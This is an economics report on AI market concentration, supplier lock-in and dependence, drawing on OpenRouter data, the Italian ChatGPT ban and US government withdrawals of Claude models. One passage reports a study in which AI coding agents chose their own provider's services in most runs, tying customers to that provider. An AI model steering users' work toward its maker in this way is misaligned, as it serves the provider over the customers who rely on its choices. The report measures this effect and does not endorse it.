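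The two estimates also cover different markets. Du tried to cover model services generally, while Akimitsu's figure covers OpenRouter's customers, who are unusual. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five models and that 70% of users use at least two providers. A company that buys everything from OpenAI has little reason to use OpenRouter. The platform's data also exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT and companies' direct contracts with developers. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI usage. Its figures probably make the market look more open than it is for a typical buyer.

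The concentration index also depends on how the market is defined. When Akimitsu counted the frontier models each organisation released in 2025, rather than usage, the index was around 490. Grouping developers by country gave about 5,539 for 2026, although that figure covers only 23 models from part of the year. Company-level figures are more useful to a customer worried about price, while country-level figures are more useful to one worried about export bans.

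Measured concentration also depends on how researchers group products. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed requests for downloadable models on the AI Ping platform and reported a concentration index equivalent to 2,020 on the usual scale. The two most popular entries, which together received 57.3% of requests, were both versions of DeepSeek's models. Treating just those two as one supplier raises the index to about 3,640.

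### Tokens or dollars

The HHI also depends on whether researchers count usage or spending. AI companies usually measure usage in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and charge different prices for them. Suppose one developer sells 40 million tokens at $5 per million, and three others each sell 20 million at $0.50 per million. The first developer has 40% of the tokens but collects $200 of the $230 that customers spend. The HHI for the same four suppliers is therefore 2,800 if researchers count tokens and about 7,600 if they count dollars.

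Borri and colleagues used licensed data from OpenRouter that showed what customers paid. They calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for the companies that made the models, and compared the first week of January 2024 with a week in mid-April 2026.

| What they counted | January 2024 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,765 | 1,565 | −11% |
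| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | −26% |
| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 | +72% |

Token use became less concentrated, but spending became more concentrated, going from the equivalent of five equal-sized firms to fewer than three. The April token figure is close to the one Akimitsu calculated from the same platform three months later.

The difference is mainly due to the low price of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. In April 2026, these models accounted for 48% of tokens but only 15% of revenue. The rest of the revenue came from closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners.

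The 72% rise does not show that individual customers lost suppliers, because OpenRouter's business changed a great deal over the period. In January 2024, open-weight models handled 84% of tokens and earned 48% of spending, so the platform may have begun with hobbyists and later attracted businesses willing to pay for closed models. The comparison also uses only two weeks. When Borri and colleagues calculated the HHI for individual models instead of companies, the HHI for spending barely moved, from 976 to 959. Customers spread their money over as many models as before, but more of those models came from the same few companies.

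Token counts and spending do not show what customers could have bought. Spending is probably the better measure for demanding work, because a customer who pays ten times as much for a closed model may have found that the cheap one could not do the job. Token counts are more informative about routine work, which cheap models already do well enough.

### Mapping who supplies whom

Market shares count each supplier separately, even when suppliers rely on one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) tries to record these connections, starting with 36 large model developers. For each developer and each month since November 2022, software searched Google for terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", and downloaded the pages it found. A language model went through each page twice and listed every pair of organisations with a relationship, along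 with the relationship's type, its direction and whether it was proposed, established or over.

The researchers then merged different names for the same organisation and removed organisations that rarely appeared, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random entries by hand. Of these, 45 were correct in every field examined, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked, in some cases because the page had disappeared. The check suggests that most recorded links are real, but it can't show how many are missing. The searches found mainly English-language pages, and private deals leave no public trace.

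Cen and colleagues calculated an HHI from each company's share of the recorded links between companies. On the usual scale, the HHI was about 200 for the whole network, 360 for AI models and 540 for computing hardware. These scores look low because the network includes thousands of companies, buyers as well as sellers. The hardware group has 740 companies, but its score is the same as if about 18 companies had equal shares of the links. Across the whole network, the best-connected 10% of companies had 80% of the links.

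These figures count links without weighting them by size, so they are not market shares. A billion-dollar chip order counts as much as a small software trial. The researchers also count a relationship again in each month that a document mentions it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appeared in all 48 months, while an equally important supplier that journalists ignored might appear once or not at all. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

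The trend is unclear too. The paper concludes that concentration is rising, and the share of links held by the top 10% has risen since late 2023. But the paper also reports that the equivalent number of equal companies has trended upwards, which means that the HHI has fallen. Both can happen if many small companies join the network while the leading group as a whole increases its lead over them.

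The map is more useful for finding suppliers that many companies share. In the hardware network, the chip designer Nvidia has direct links to 165 organisations outside its cluster of close partners, compared with 48 for its rival AMD. The data also show that OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, although Google sells competing models. A customer who switches from Google's models to OpenAI's could therefore still rely on Google's data centres.

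### Three suppliers on one cloud

Shared suppliers can make several options disappear together. Suppose the clinic can buy scan-reading software from three companies, each with a third of the market, so the HHI is 3,333. Each company runs its software on a cloud service that is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. (Real services are usually much more reliable, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple.)

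If the companies use three different clouds that fail independently, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is about 32 seconds a year. If two of the companies share a cloud, the clinic loses all three for about 53 minutes a year. If all three share one, it loses them for 88 hours a year. The HHI for the software is 3,333 in every case.

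The clinic whose three AI companies all use the same cloud still has a real choice while that cloud is working, because the companies compete on price and accuracy and it can leave one that performs badly. During a cloud outage, however, its only backup is radiologists who can read scans unaided.

Researchers can detect this problem by recalculating concentration for each input the suppliers share. In the last case, the HHI for the cloud is 10,000. Akimitsu's figures suggest how common such overlaps might be. With an HHI of 1,410, two randomly chosen dollars of cloud spending go to the same company about 14% of the time. For advanced packaging, the figure is 81%. Two AI companies on different clouds are therefore likely to depend on chips from the same packaging plants. A failure there would do damage more slowly than a cloud outage, because it would stop deliveries of new chips but leave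 existing ones running.

### Does concentration mean lost choice?

Economists have warned against treating the HHI as a direct measure of market power. Akimitsu reviews several of these warnings, including Carl Shapiro's point that concentration can rise because an efficient company wins customers. Suppose the largest of the four suppliers in the example improves its product and its share grows from 40% to 70%, leaving the others with 10% each. The HHI rises from 3,000 to 5,200, but customers can still choose among the same four suppliers, one of which now has a better product. The index can also stay the same while options disappear, for instance if all four suppliers stop selling to small clinics.

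National figures can also mislead. According to research that Akimitsu cites, concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a large chain opens in a town that had one shop, which raises the chain's national share and gives residents another choice.

Falling prices are some evidence that AI suppliers compete, and they make services affordable to more customers. Du reports that the price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Google's more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Prices in the cheapest group of models halved about every 1.1 years, though individual prices varied widely around that trend. Prices of the most expensive models did not fall steadily. Borri and colleagues found that what OpenRouter customers actually paid per token fell much less, by about half between January 2024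 and April 2026. The two studies cover different periods, but customers also seem to have spent some of the savings on better models.

New suppliers have sometimes brought prices down sharply. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered R1, a model of the same kind, for $0.55. Entering the market can also cost less than the largest projects do. In Du's data, training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.4 million, compared with $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

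The leading models change more often than the companies behind them. Borri and colleagues found that, on average, 35% of the ten models with the highest spending were still in the top ten 12 weeks later. For the companies, the figure was 80%. Akimitsu also cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that the advantages of scale in computing, data and talent push the market towards a few developers.

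Open-weight models are probably the strongest reason to doubt that a concentrated market leaves customers without choices. Once a developer has published a model, other companies can offer it, and anyone with suitable computers can keep running a copy even if the developer closes. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 29 hosting companies on AI Ping offered at least one DeepSeek model. Customers could switch hosts and keep using the same model, although speed, reliability and the length of text it could handle varied between hosts. Counting DeepSeek as a single supplier leaves out these alternatives.

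The supply of open-weight models has become more varied. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that concentration was high until late 2022, then fell steeply. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight usage on OpenRouter in late 2024, while a year later no single model had more than about a quarter. Its researchers work for OpenRouter and one of its investors, which have an interest in showing a lively market, but Borri and colleagues' token figures also point to wider use of different suppliers.

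A model that is free to download is not always usable, though. The clinic would need the computers and staff to run it, and a company to hold responsible if the model missed a tumour. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that downloadable models still poorly serve customers who need an accountable supplier. It also notes that many users still pay several times as much for closed models, which it treats as evidence of high switching costs, but better quality could explain at least some of this spending. Several Western governments have also debated restricting Chinese models, which accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter usage in July 2026.

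Open-weight models do not widen the choice of chips. A clinic that runs its own copy avoids depending on the model developer and the cloud company, but its processor probably still came from the one company that supplies 86% of them and was packaged by TSMC. The case that buyers have lost choice is therefore much stronger upstream, where they have few or no substitutes, than in the market for models.

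The HHI gets a partial grade as a measure of lost options in the upstream layers, where the number of suppliers is close to the number of options buyers have. It gets a poor grade for AI models because it can rise or fall while everyone's options stay the same, and because the result depends on what researchers count. On the same platform over the same period, it fell by 26% under one count and rose by 72% under another.

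At every layer, the figures are weak evidence that AI caused the concentration. They are snapshots or trends without a comparison group, and some of the concentration predates the AI boom. The index for gallium, for example, was already 9,401 in 2020. In the model market, concentration was high in early 2023 because one company dominated a new product. Even that near-monopoly gave customers an option they did not have when nobody sold such a product.

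## Switching costs and lock-in to one supplier

Market shares show how many suppliers exist, but not how hard it is for a customer to leave one. A switching cost is the money, time or quality a customer loses by moving to another supplier. Customers are locked in when switching costs keep them with a supplier they would otherwise leave.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, draw on older economic theory in which switching costs give a company power over its existing customers. The company can charge little at first and raise the price once customers depend on it. In Burnat and Davidson's own model, locked-in customers also have less reason to check a supplier's work, because they can't do much about what they find. In their worked example, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 lowers the chance of harm from 37% to 27%, because customers monitor more and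 the supplier takes more care. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the example is not evidence about real suppliers.

### What ties a customer to an AI supplier

Software built on an AI model sends it written instructions, called prompts, which staff often refine by trial and error until that model responds well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on other models, using 400 questions from a language-reasoning test. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than with those models' ordinary prompts. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for a DeepSeek model usually still beat the original prompts on Llama and GPT-4.1, but by less than on DeepSeek, and in a few cases they did worse.

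Some prompts transfer easily between models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts for one model and ran them on others. Prompts shortened for a small Google model scored 96.7% on average across five other models. A customer who switches therefore seems to lose some of the benefit of tuning, but can tune again for the new model. Checking the results may cost more, since a company with 300 prompts won't know in advance which will fail.

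Many systems also let the model use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that suppliers use different formats for tool requests, so customers who switch need adapters. A shared standard called MCP reduces this work, but applications still handle logins and the choice of model differently.

Fine-tuning a closed model (training it further on a customer's own examples) also ties the customer to the supplier, because the customer can't take the fine-tuned version to a competitor. The customer can reuse the examples but has to pay for training and testing again. A customer who fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep the result and run it anywhere.

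Stored history makes it harder for both individuals and companies to switch suppliers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists past chats, and the personalisation built on them, among the things that don't move easily between suppliers. Companies can also lose a discount if they switch during a long conversation, because each new request includes everything said so far, and suppliers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached.

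Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, measured the effect of losing this discount when a customer moves a long history between one pair of providers. For the first request after the move, the new provider charged 13 to 26 times as much as the old one charged for the same history when cached. The increase came from losing the cache, since the new provider's price for uncached history was 44% to 47% lower than the old provider's. Later requests would be cheaper if the new provider also cached the text, and a customer could avoid the charge by switching providers between conversations. Lu and colleagues did not measure other migration costs, such as staff time.

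AI coding agents can tie a customer to one supplier without anyone deciding to. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) recorded which company's services coding agents built into new software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google services in 76% of the runs where the researchers could identify a main choice, and GPT-5.4 chose services affiliated with OpenAI in 27%. When Gemini 2.5 Flash started with Google services, it scored 90% on the study's measure of how much later files kept using them. The agents may sometimes have chosen these services on merit, but a customer who later wants to leave would still have to rewrite several files instead of one.

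Contracts can also lock customers in by requiring a minimum spend or a long notice period, and cloud companies often charge customers to transfer data out. A customer's choice of cloud can determine which models are easy to use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, report that during their study Microsoft's Azure cloud sold OpenAI's models, while Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's. Azure has since added Anthropic's models, so its customers can use them without switching clouds.

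### Telling lock-in from satisfaction

If 95% of clinics renew with the same supplier each year, they may be trapped, or they may be happy with the product. Economists separate these explanations with a model of how customers choose. The value, or utility, that a customer gets from a supplier is:

U = q − b × p + s × L + e

Here q is the quality of the product as this customer sees it, p is the price, and b is how much the customer dislikes each extra dollar. L is 1 for the supplier the customer used last period and 0 for any other, so s is the advantage of staying with that supplier. e covers everything else that affects the choice and varies unpredictably. The customer picks the supplier with the highest U.

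Raising the current supplier's price by one dollar lowers its utility by b, so a rise of s/b dollars cancels its advantage of s. The switching cost is therefore s/b dollars.

Suppose a clinic pays supplier A $40,000 a year, while supplier B charges $35,000 for equally good software. Quality is 10 for both, b is 0.2 per thousand dollars, and s is 2. Leaving out e, B's utility is 10 − 7 = 3. A's utility is 10 − 8 = 2 for a new customer, but 4 for a clinic that already uses A. The switching cost is 2 / 0.2 = 10 thousand dollars, so B's $5,000 discount would not make the average clinic switch.

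Under the usual assumption about e (the logit model), the share of clinics that choose A is 1 / (1 + exp(U_B − U_A)). This gives 73% of A's existing customers but only 27% of new ones.

Satisfied customers can produce the same renewal rate. Suppose s is zero, but A's customers rate its quality at 12 because it suits their work. A's utility is again 12 − 8 = 4, and 73% of them stay. A temporary price cut can distinguish the two cases. Suppose B lowers its price to $25,000 for one year, then returns it to $35,000.

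| Clinics that began with A | If locked in | If they prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A at normal prices | 73% | 73% |
| Choose A during B's price cut | 27% | 27% |
| Return to A afterwards, among those who left | 5% | 73% |

If switching costs had kept the clinics with A, the same costs now keep them with B, but if the clinics preferred A, most of them go back. The test isn't perfect, because a clinic might stay with B after discovering that it likes B's software. The model also covers only one year. A clinic that expected to save $5,000 in each of the next three years might pay $10,000 to switch.

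If a competitor releases a better product and new customers choose it much more often than existing customers do, switching costs may be keeping the existing customers from moving. This comparison works only if both groups have similar needs. Similarly, if customers temporarily lose access to a supplier and few return when it comes back, something besides preference was probably keeping them there.

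Price tests are difficult for AI models because prices rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep the same price for as long as they are on sale. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, calculated that about 0.02% of the variation in prices on OpenRouter came from individual models changing price, and the rest came from differences between models.

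Lisk's student thesis avoided this problem by grouping each company's models into products whose average price did change. When one product's price rose, demand for products of the same type, open or closed, responded about 15 times as strongly as demand for the other type. Customers therefore seem reluctant to move between open and closed models. But Lisk's demand model has no term for a customer's previous supplier, so it can't show whether switching costs or preference explains this.

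Even switching between companies that host the same open-weight model is hard to study. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut by one host raised that host's usage by slightly more than 1%. Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with more detailed OpenRouter data and found no statistically significant effect.

### What the usage data show

Multi-homing means using two or more competing suppliers at the same time. Customers who do this can usually shift work between them quickly, so the amount of multi-homing is a common indicator of how easily customers could leave a supplier.

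Demirer and colleagues found that, among companies using models on Azure, the share using only one in a given month fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to slightly over 50% in mid-2025. Most companies that used several models still did more than 90% of their work with one. The researchers conclude that companies were mainly trying out alternatives, although a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15% of their work.

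These figures count models, and OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time. A company that used two OpenAI models would count as using several, even though it had one supplier. A company that used OpenAI on Azure and Anthropic on Amazon's cloud would appear to have only one supplier. The data therefore show whether companies spread their work across models, but are little help in measuring multi-homing between suppliers.

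*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines OpenRouter usage around three model releases in early 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly gained users without an obvious fall in use of any competitor. The Google models seem to have attracted new work, while existing Claude users seem to have upgraded to the newer Claude model.

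Price and test scores don't fully explain why Claude's users stayed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the test didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked better with coding tools. Only the last is clearly a switching cost. The evidence from the releases also comes only from before-and-after comparisons.

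Fradkin found that popular applications on OpenRouter used a mix of models, but this could happen even if each user used only one, with half on Claude and half on Gemini. Borri and colleagues tracked individual applications and found much less mixing. In April 2026, 35.8% used two or more models, down from 38.3% in 2025, and the median application sent all its tokens to one model. The share of API keys (the credentials that let software use the service) used with two or more models rose slightly, from 48.7% to 51.8%.

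The low figure for applications is compatible with 70% of OpenRouter accounts using at least two providers, because an account can run several applications and can change models over time. A developer who moves every application from Claude to Gemini in March has switched supplier, but each application may still use only one model in any given month.

Customers often change models. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, because none of them existed then. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year. But market shares can shift quickly in a fast-growing market without existing customers switching. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter traffic, yet *The Reaction of Financial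 Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that total usage of those models was still rising. Their share was low because other suppliers were gaining new work faster, which can happen even if few customers leave.

Borri and colleagues also followed new accounts for 12 weeks. Depending on the provider, 41% to 58% used the same provider again, and 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week. This low retention is evidence against strong lock-in on OpenRouter itself. But some of the accounts that disappeared may have stopped using AI or started buying directly from the provider.

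Individual chatbot users seem to combine products more freely than companies do. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had at least two assistants, and 52.9% had at least three. The researchers interpret this as a sign of low switching costs. But their sample was unusually comfortable with technology, and opening a second account is easier than moving existing conversations into it.

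### Why OpenRouter understates lock-in

OpenRouter exists to make switching between models easy. A customer has one account and one bill, and can often change models by editing the model's name in the software. A company that buys directly from OpenAI and wants to try Anthropic may need a new contract, a privacy review and changes to its code. Demirer and colleagues also describe such platforms as lowering switching costs. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to want several suppliers.

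Changing models is easy on OpenRouter, so estimates of switching based on its data are probably too high for companies that buy directly from one supplier. Most applications on OpenRouter still use only one model, which suggests that relying on one model is weak evidence of lock-in. An application may need only one good model, just as a clinic with three suppliers to choose from may need only one scan reader.

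### Cloud fees and portability rules

Regulators have studied switching more closely in cloud computing than in AI models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that very few customers change cloud provider in a given year, and identified technical differences and data-transfer fees as obstacles. In 2025 its inquiry group recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. The low switching rate alone would be weak evidence, for the reasons above, but the fees and technical differences are direct evidence that leaving is expensive and difficult. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) applies the authority's concern to AI and proposes checking whether experience with one family of models makes that family cheaper to use without making others easier to adopt.

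The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching and help customers move their data. It also phases out switching charges, including fees for transferring data out. Ending these charges should help a clinic with a large archive of scans, because transfer fees usually rise with the amount of data. It will do less for a customer whose main costs are retuning prompts and retraining staff, since prompts are small text files that already cost almost nothing to transfer.

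Ending the fees could also serve as one of the price tests described earlier. If many customers leave soon afterwards, the fees were probably keeping them from switching. If few leave, the rest may be satisfied, or their other switching costs may be larger than the fees were.

Individuals face a similar problem when they want to transfer a chatbot's memory of them to another chatbot. *Don't Start Over* (2026) tested a method for transferring personalised prompts between models without retraining on the user's original data. The researchers moved the prompts through a chain of five models, and performance dipped slightly at one step, so some of this information can survive a change of model. But the experiments used downloadable models, so they don't show whether someone could move a complete history between commercial chatbots.

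### How long it takes to remove an embedded model

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) described the report as warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), those figures refer to earlier technology. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The foreword says that replacing AI models that have been adapted and built into other products "can take months of work."

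According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash told investigators it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could stop most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Counting these families would make the company look heavily dependent, although most of them seem easy to replace. The six-month figure is an estimate by a company under investigation, and no one has tested it by removing the model.

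The report on the House inquiry also describes Airbnb and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. Until then, Anysphere's customers didn't know they were using it, so they couldn't have planned to replace it.

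DoorDash and Airbnb are less tied to the Chinese developers of their models than customers of a closed model would be to its developer. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing, and they can keep running their copies even if the developers change the terms for newer versions. Their switching costs would matter most if the US government banned the models, or if the models fell so far behind that the companies needed to replace them. The chairs warn that some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

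### Indicators an organisation could collect

An organisation can learn more about its own switching costs from its contracts and trial migrations than from market data.

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Re-tender rate | Expiring contracts opened to competing bids, divided by all expiring contracts | A company may invite bids with no intention of leaving |
| Migration time | Days from the decision to leave until the replacement passes the same tests | Easy systems usually move first |
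| Cost per migrated workflow | All migration spending, divided by the number of workflows that work afterwards | Staff time and the cost of running two systems are easy to leave out |
| Share of contracts with a tested exit | Contracts where the organisation has run the work on a replacement, divided by all contracts | A short test may miss rare tasks |

A workflow here is a complete job, such as turning a scan into a report. If a hospital group spends $90,000 trying to move ten workflows to a new system and six pass their tests there, the cost is $15,000 per migrated workflow. Dividing by all ten would give $9,000, but that would count the four failures as migrated.

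The share of tested exits is probably the most useful of these indicators. If the group has 20 AI contracts and 12 include a right to leave with its data, 60% have a contractual exit. If the group has run the work elsewhere for only three of the 20, the tested share is 15%.

A tested exit or completed migration is a good measure of lock-in because it shows whether the customer can switch suppliers. Multi-homing, or using more than one supplier, is a partial measure because a second supplier helps only if it can do the same work, and a customer with one supplier may still be free to leave. The switching rate is a poor measure because satisfied customers may switch as rarely as trapped ones.

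All the evidence so far is weak on whether AI caused the lock-in. None of the usage studies estimates s, so they can't separate lock-in from preference. Nor do they compare customers' ties with those they would have had without AI. Some ties, such as cloud contracts and data-transfer fees, existed before companies bought AI models. DoorDash's six-month estimate comes closest to measuring a tie that AI created, but it covers only one model at one company.

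## Outages, bans and withdrawals as tests of dependence

An organisation's dependence on AI is the harm it would suffer if its AI stopped tomorrow and no substitute was available. A completed migration shows that the organisation can replace one AI supplier with another, but not how much harm it would suffer without any. Usage figures do not reveal dependence either, because a clinic that can still read scans unaided and one that cannot may have identical records until the software fails.

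Sudden losses of access to AI also make good natural experiments, because organisations choose when to adopt it but not when a regulator bans a tool or a data centre fails.

### Measuring the loss

Immediate output loss is the percentage by which output falls below normal on the first day. Time to recovery is the number of days until output returns to normal. Total loss is the sum of the daily shortfalls:

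Total loss = Σ (N − Yₜ) / N

N is normal daily output and Yₜ is actual output on day t, so the result is in days of normal output.

Suppose two firms each lose 30% of their output on day one, then recover at a steady pace. The first is 15% short on day two and back to normal on day three, so its total loss is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 days of output. The second recovers by 0.75 percentage points a day, so it takes 40 days and loses 6.15 days of output in total, almost 14 times as much. If it had stayed 30% down for all 40 days and then recovered at once, it would have lost 12 days of output.

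Short outages reveal little about recovery, because the service usually returns before anyone has seriously tried to manage without it. A three-hour outage might stop all of a team's usual work yet reduce total output very little, if staff do other jobs while they wait and catch up the next day. To account for this catching up, evaluators should add up the daily shortfalls in output until the team has cleared its backlog, subtracting any output above normal.

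A large loss can also mean that the AI was very useful. Suppose a firm wrote 100 reports a week before it had AI and writes 130 with it. If an outage cuts output to 100, the firm loses 23% but is no worse off than before it adopted AI. If output falls to 80, the firm loses 38%, and 20 of the 50 missing reports are ones it could once have written without AI. Telling these cases apart requires a record of output before AI, adjusted for anything else that has changed since.

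### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on 28 April. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so the episode is evidence about early dependence, not about dependence among people who have worked with AI for years.

Two studies measured how the ban affected developers' output on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Both compared the change in Italian developers' output with the change in nearby countries. For example, if output rose by 1% in Italy and 5% in those countries, the estimated effect would be a loss of about 4%. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at the first few days, while Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed developers for 16 weeks.

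| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes per week |
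| All users | No significant change | 6.4% fall |
| Less experienced users | About 8% rise | 15.2% fall |

In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, about 23% of users did productive work on an average day. The estimated effect of the ban was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, but the 95% range ran from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so the share of active users could have fallen by up to about 4% in relative terms. Italian users' chance of closing an issue (a bug report or change request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

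Bonabi and colleagues object that four days is too short, because software work runs in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. Their own estimate is 6.4%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 10%. A fall of 2% to 4% would fit both studies' overall results, so the two may conflict less than they seem to, although the studies measure output differently.

The longer study also gives rough values for two of the three quantities. In the first week of the ban, Italian output was 7.9% lower than in the week before. A loss of 6.4% for four weeks adds up to about a quarter of a week's output, or a little over one working day per developer. Time to recovery is unclear, because the estimated shortfall shrank to 0.7% in the third week and then grew to 7.4% in the fourth. Output returned to normal after the ban, but developers had ChatGPT back by then, so the recovery doesn't show that they could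 have adapted without it.

Even these estimates may overstate the loss. Relative to France and Portugal, Italian output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the study than in the week before the ban, so it may already have been falling. None of the differences before the ban is statistically significant. But if the comparison uses only the last four weeks before the ban, the weekly estimates imply that output fell by about 4%.

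The results for less experienced developers are harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting novices or giving them faulty code they couldn't recognise as faulty. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices relied on it too heavily or lacked the expertise to keep up without it. Study length probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Bonabi and colleagues report similar overall results when they use only the first week of the ban. The studies also defined inexperience differently. One counted anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half of users, while the other counted only the newest quarter. Bonabi and colleagues add that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban, but the remaining shortfall was not statistically significant.

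Neither study observed developers with no AI at all. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped after the ban, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. The researchers disagree about other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether Copilot had reduced the ban's effect. Output fell by 5.2% in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects where it did not. This would fit Copilot having helped a little, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

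### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three years later, on 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June, and eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* described it as the first of the company's "Mythos-class" models that ordinary Claude users could try. On 1 July, ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported the end of the ban, 19 days after it began.

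The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a weak test of dependence. Customers had used it for three days, too short a time to lose skills or rebuild a business around it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), all its other models stayed available. For most customers, output would probably have fallen no lower than it was on 8 June.

Usage records could show whether customers went back to older Claude models, moved to a competitor or stopped work, and how many returned in July. Anthropic's statement, published on the day of the order, apologises for the disruption but doesn't estimate its size. The company's investor prospectus later warned that government actions could reduce revenue and disrupt business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That warning is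 about harm to the supplier, and such harm could be large even if customers switched easily.

The episode is much better evidence that a government order can remove an option worldwide without notice. The order targeted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. Data on market shares or switching costs would not have revealed this risk. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and said AI companies and their customers would have to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Companies that run their own copies of open-weight models don't face this kind of remote shutdown.

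### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US military had built Claude into working systems before deciding to stop using it, so its experience is better evidence of what an established customer faces. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court record. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the company refused a demand to allow all lawful uses. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which set a deadline of 2 September.

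In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

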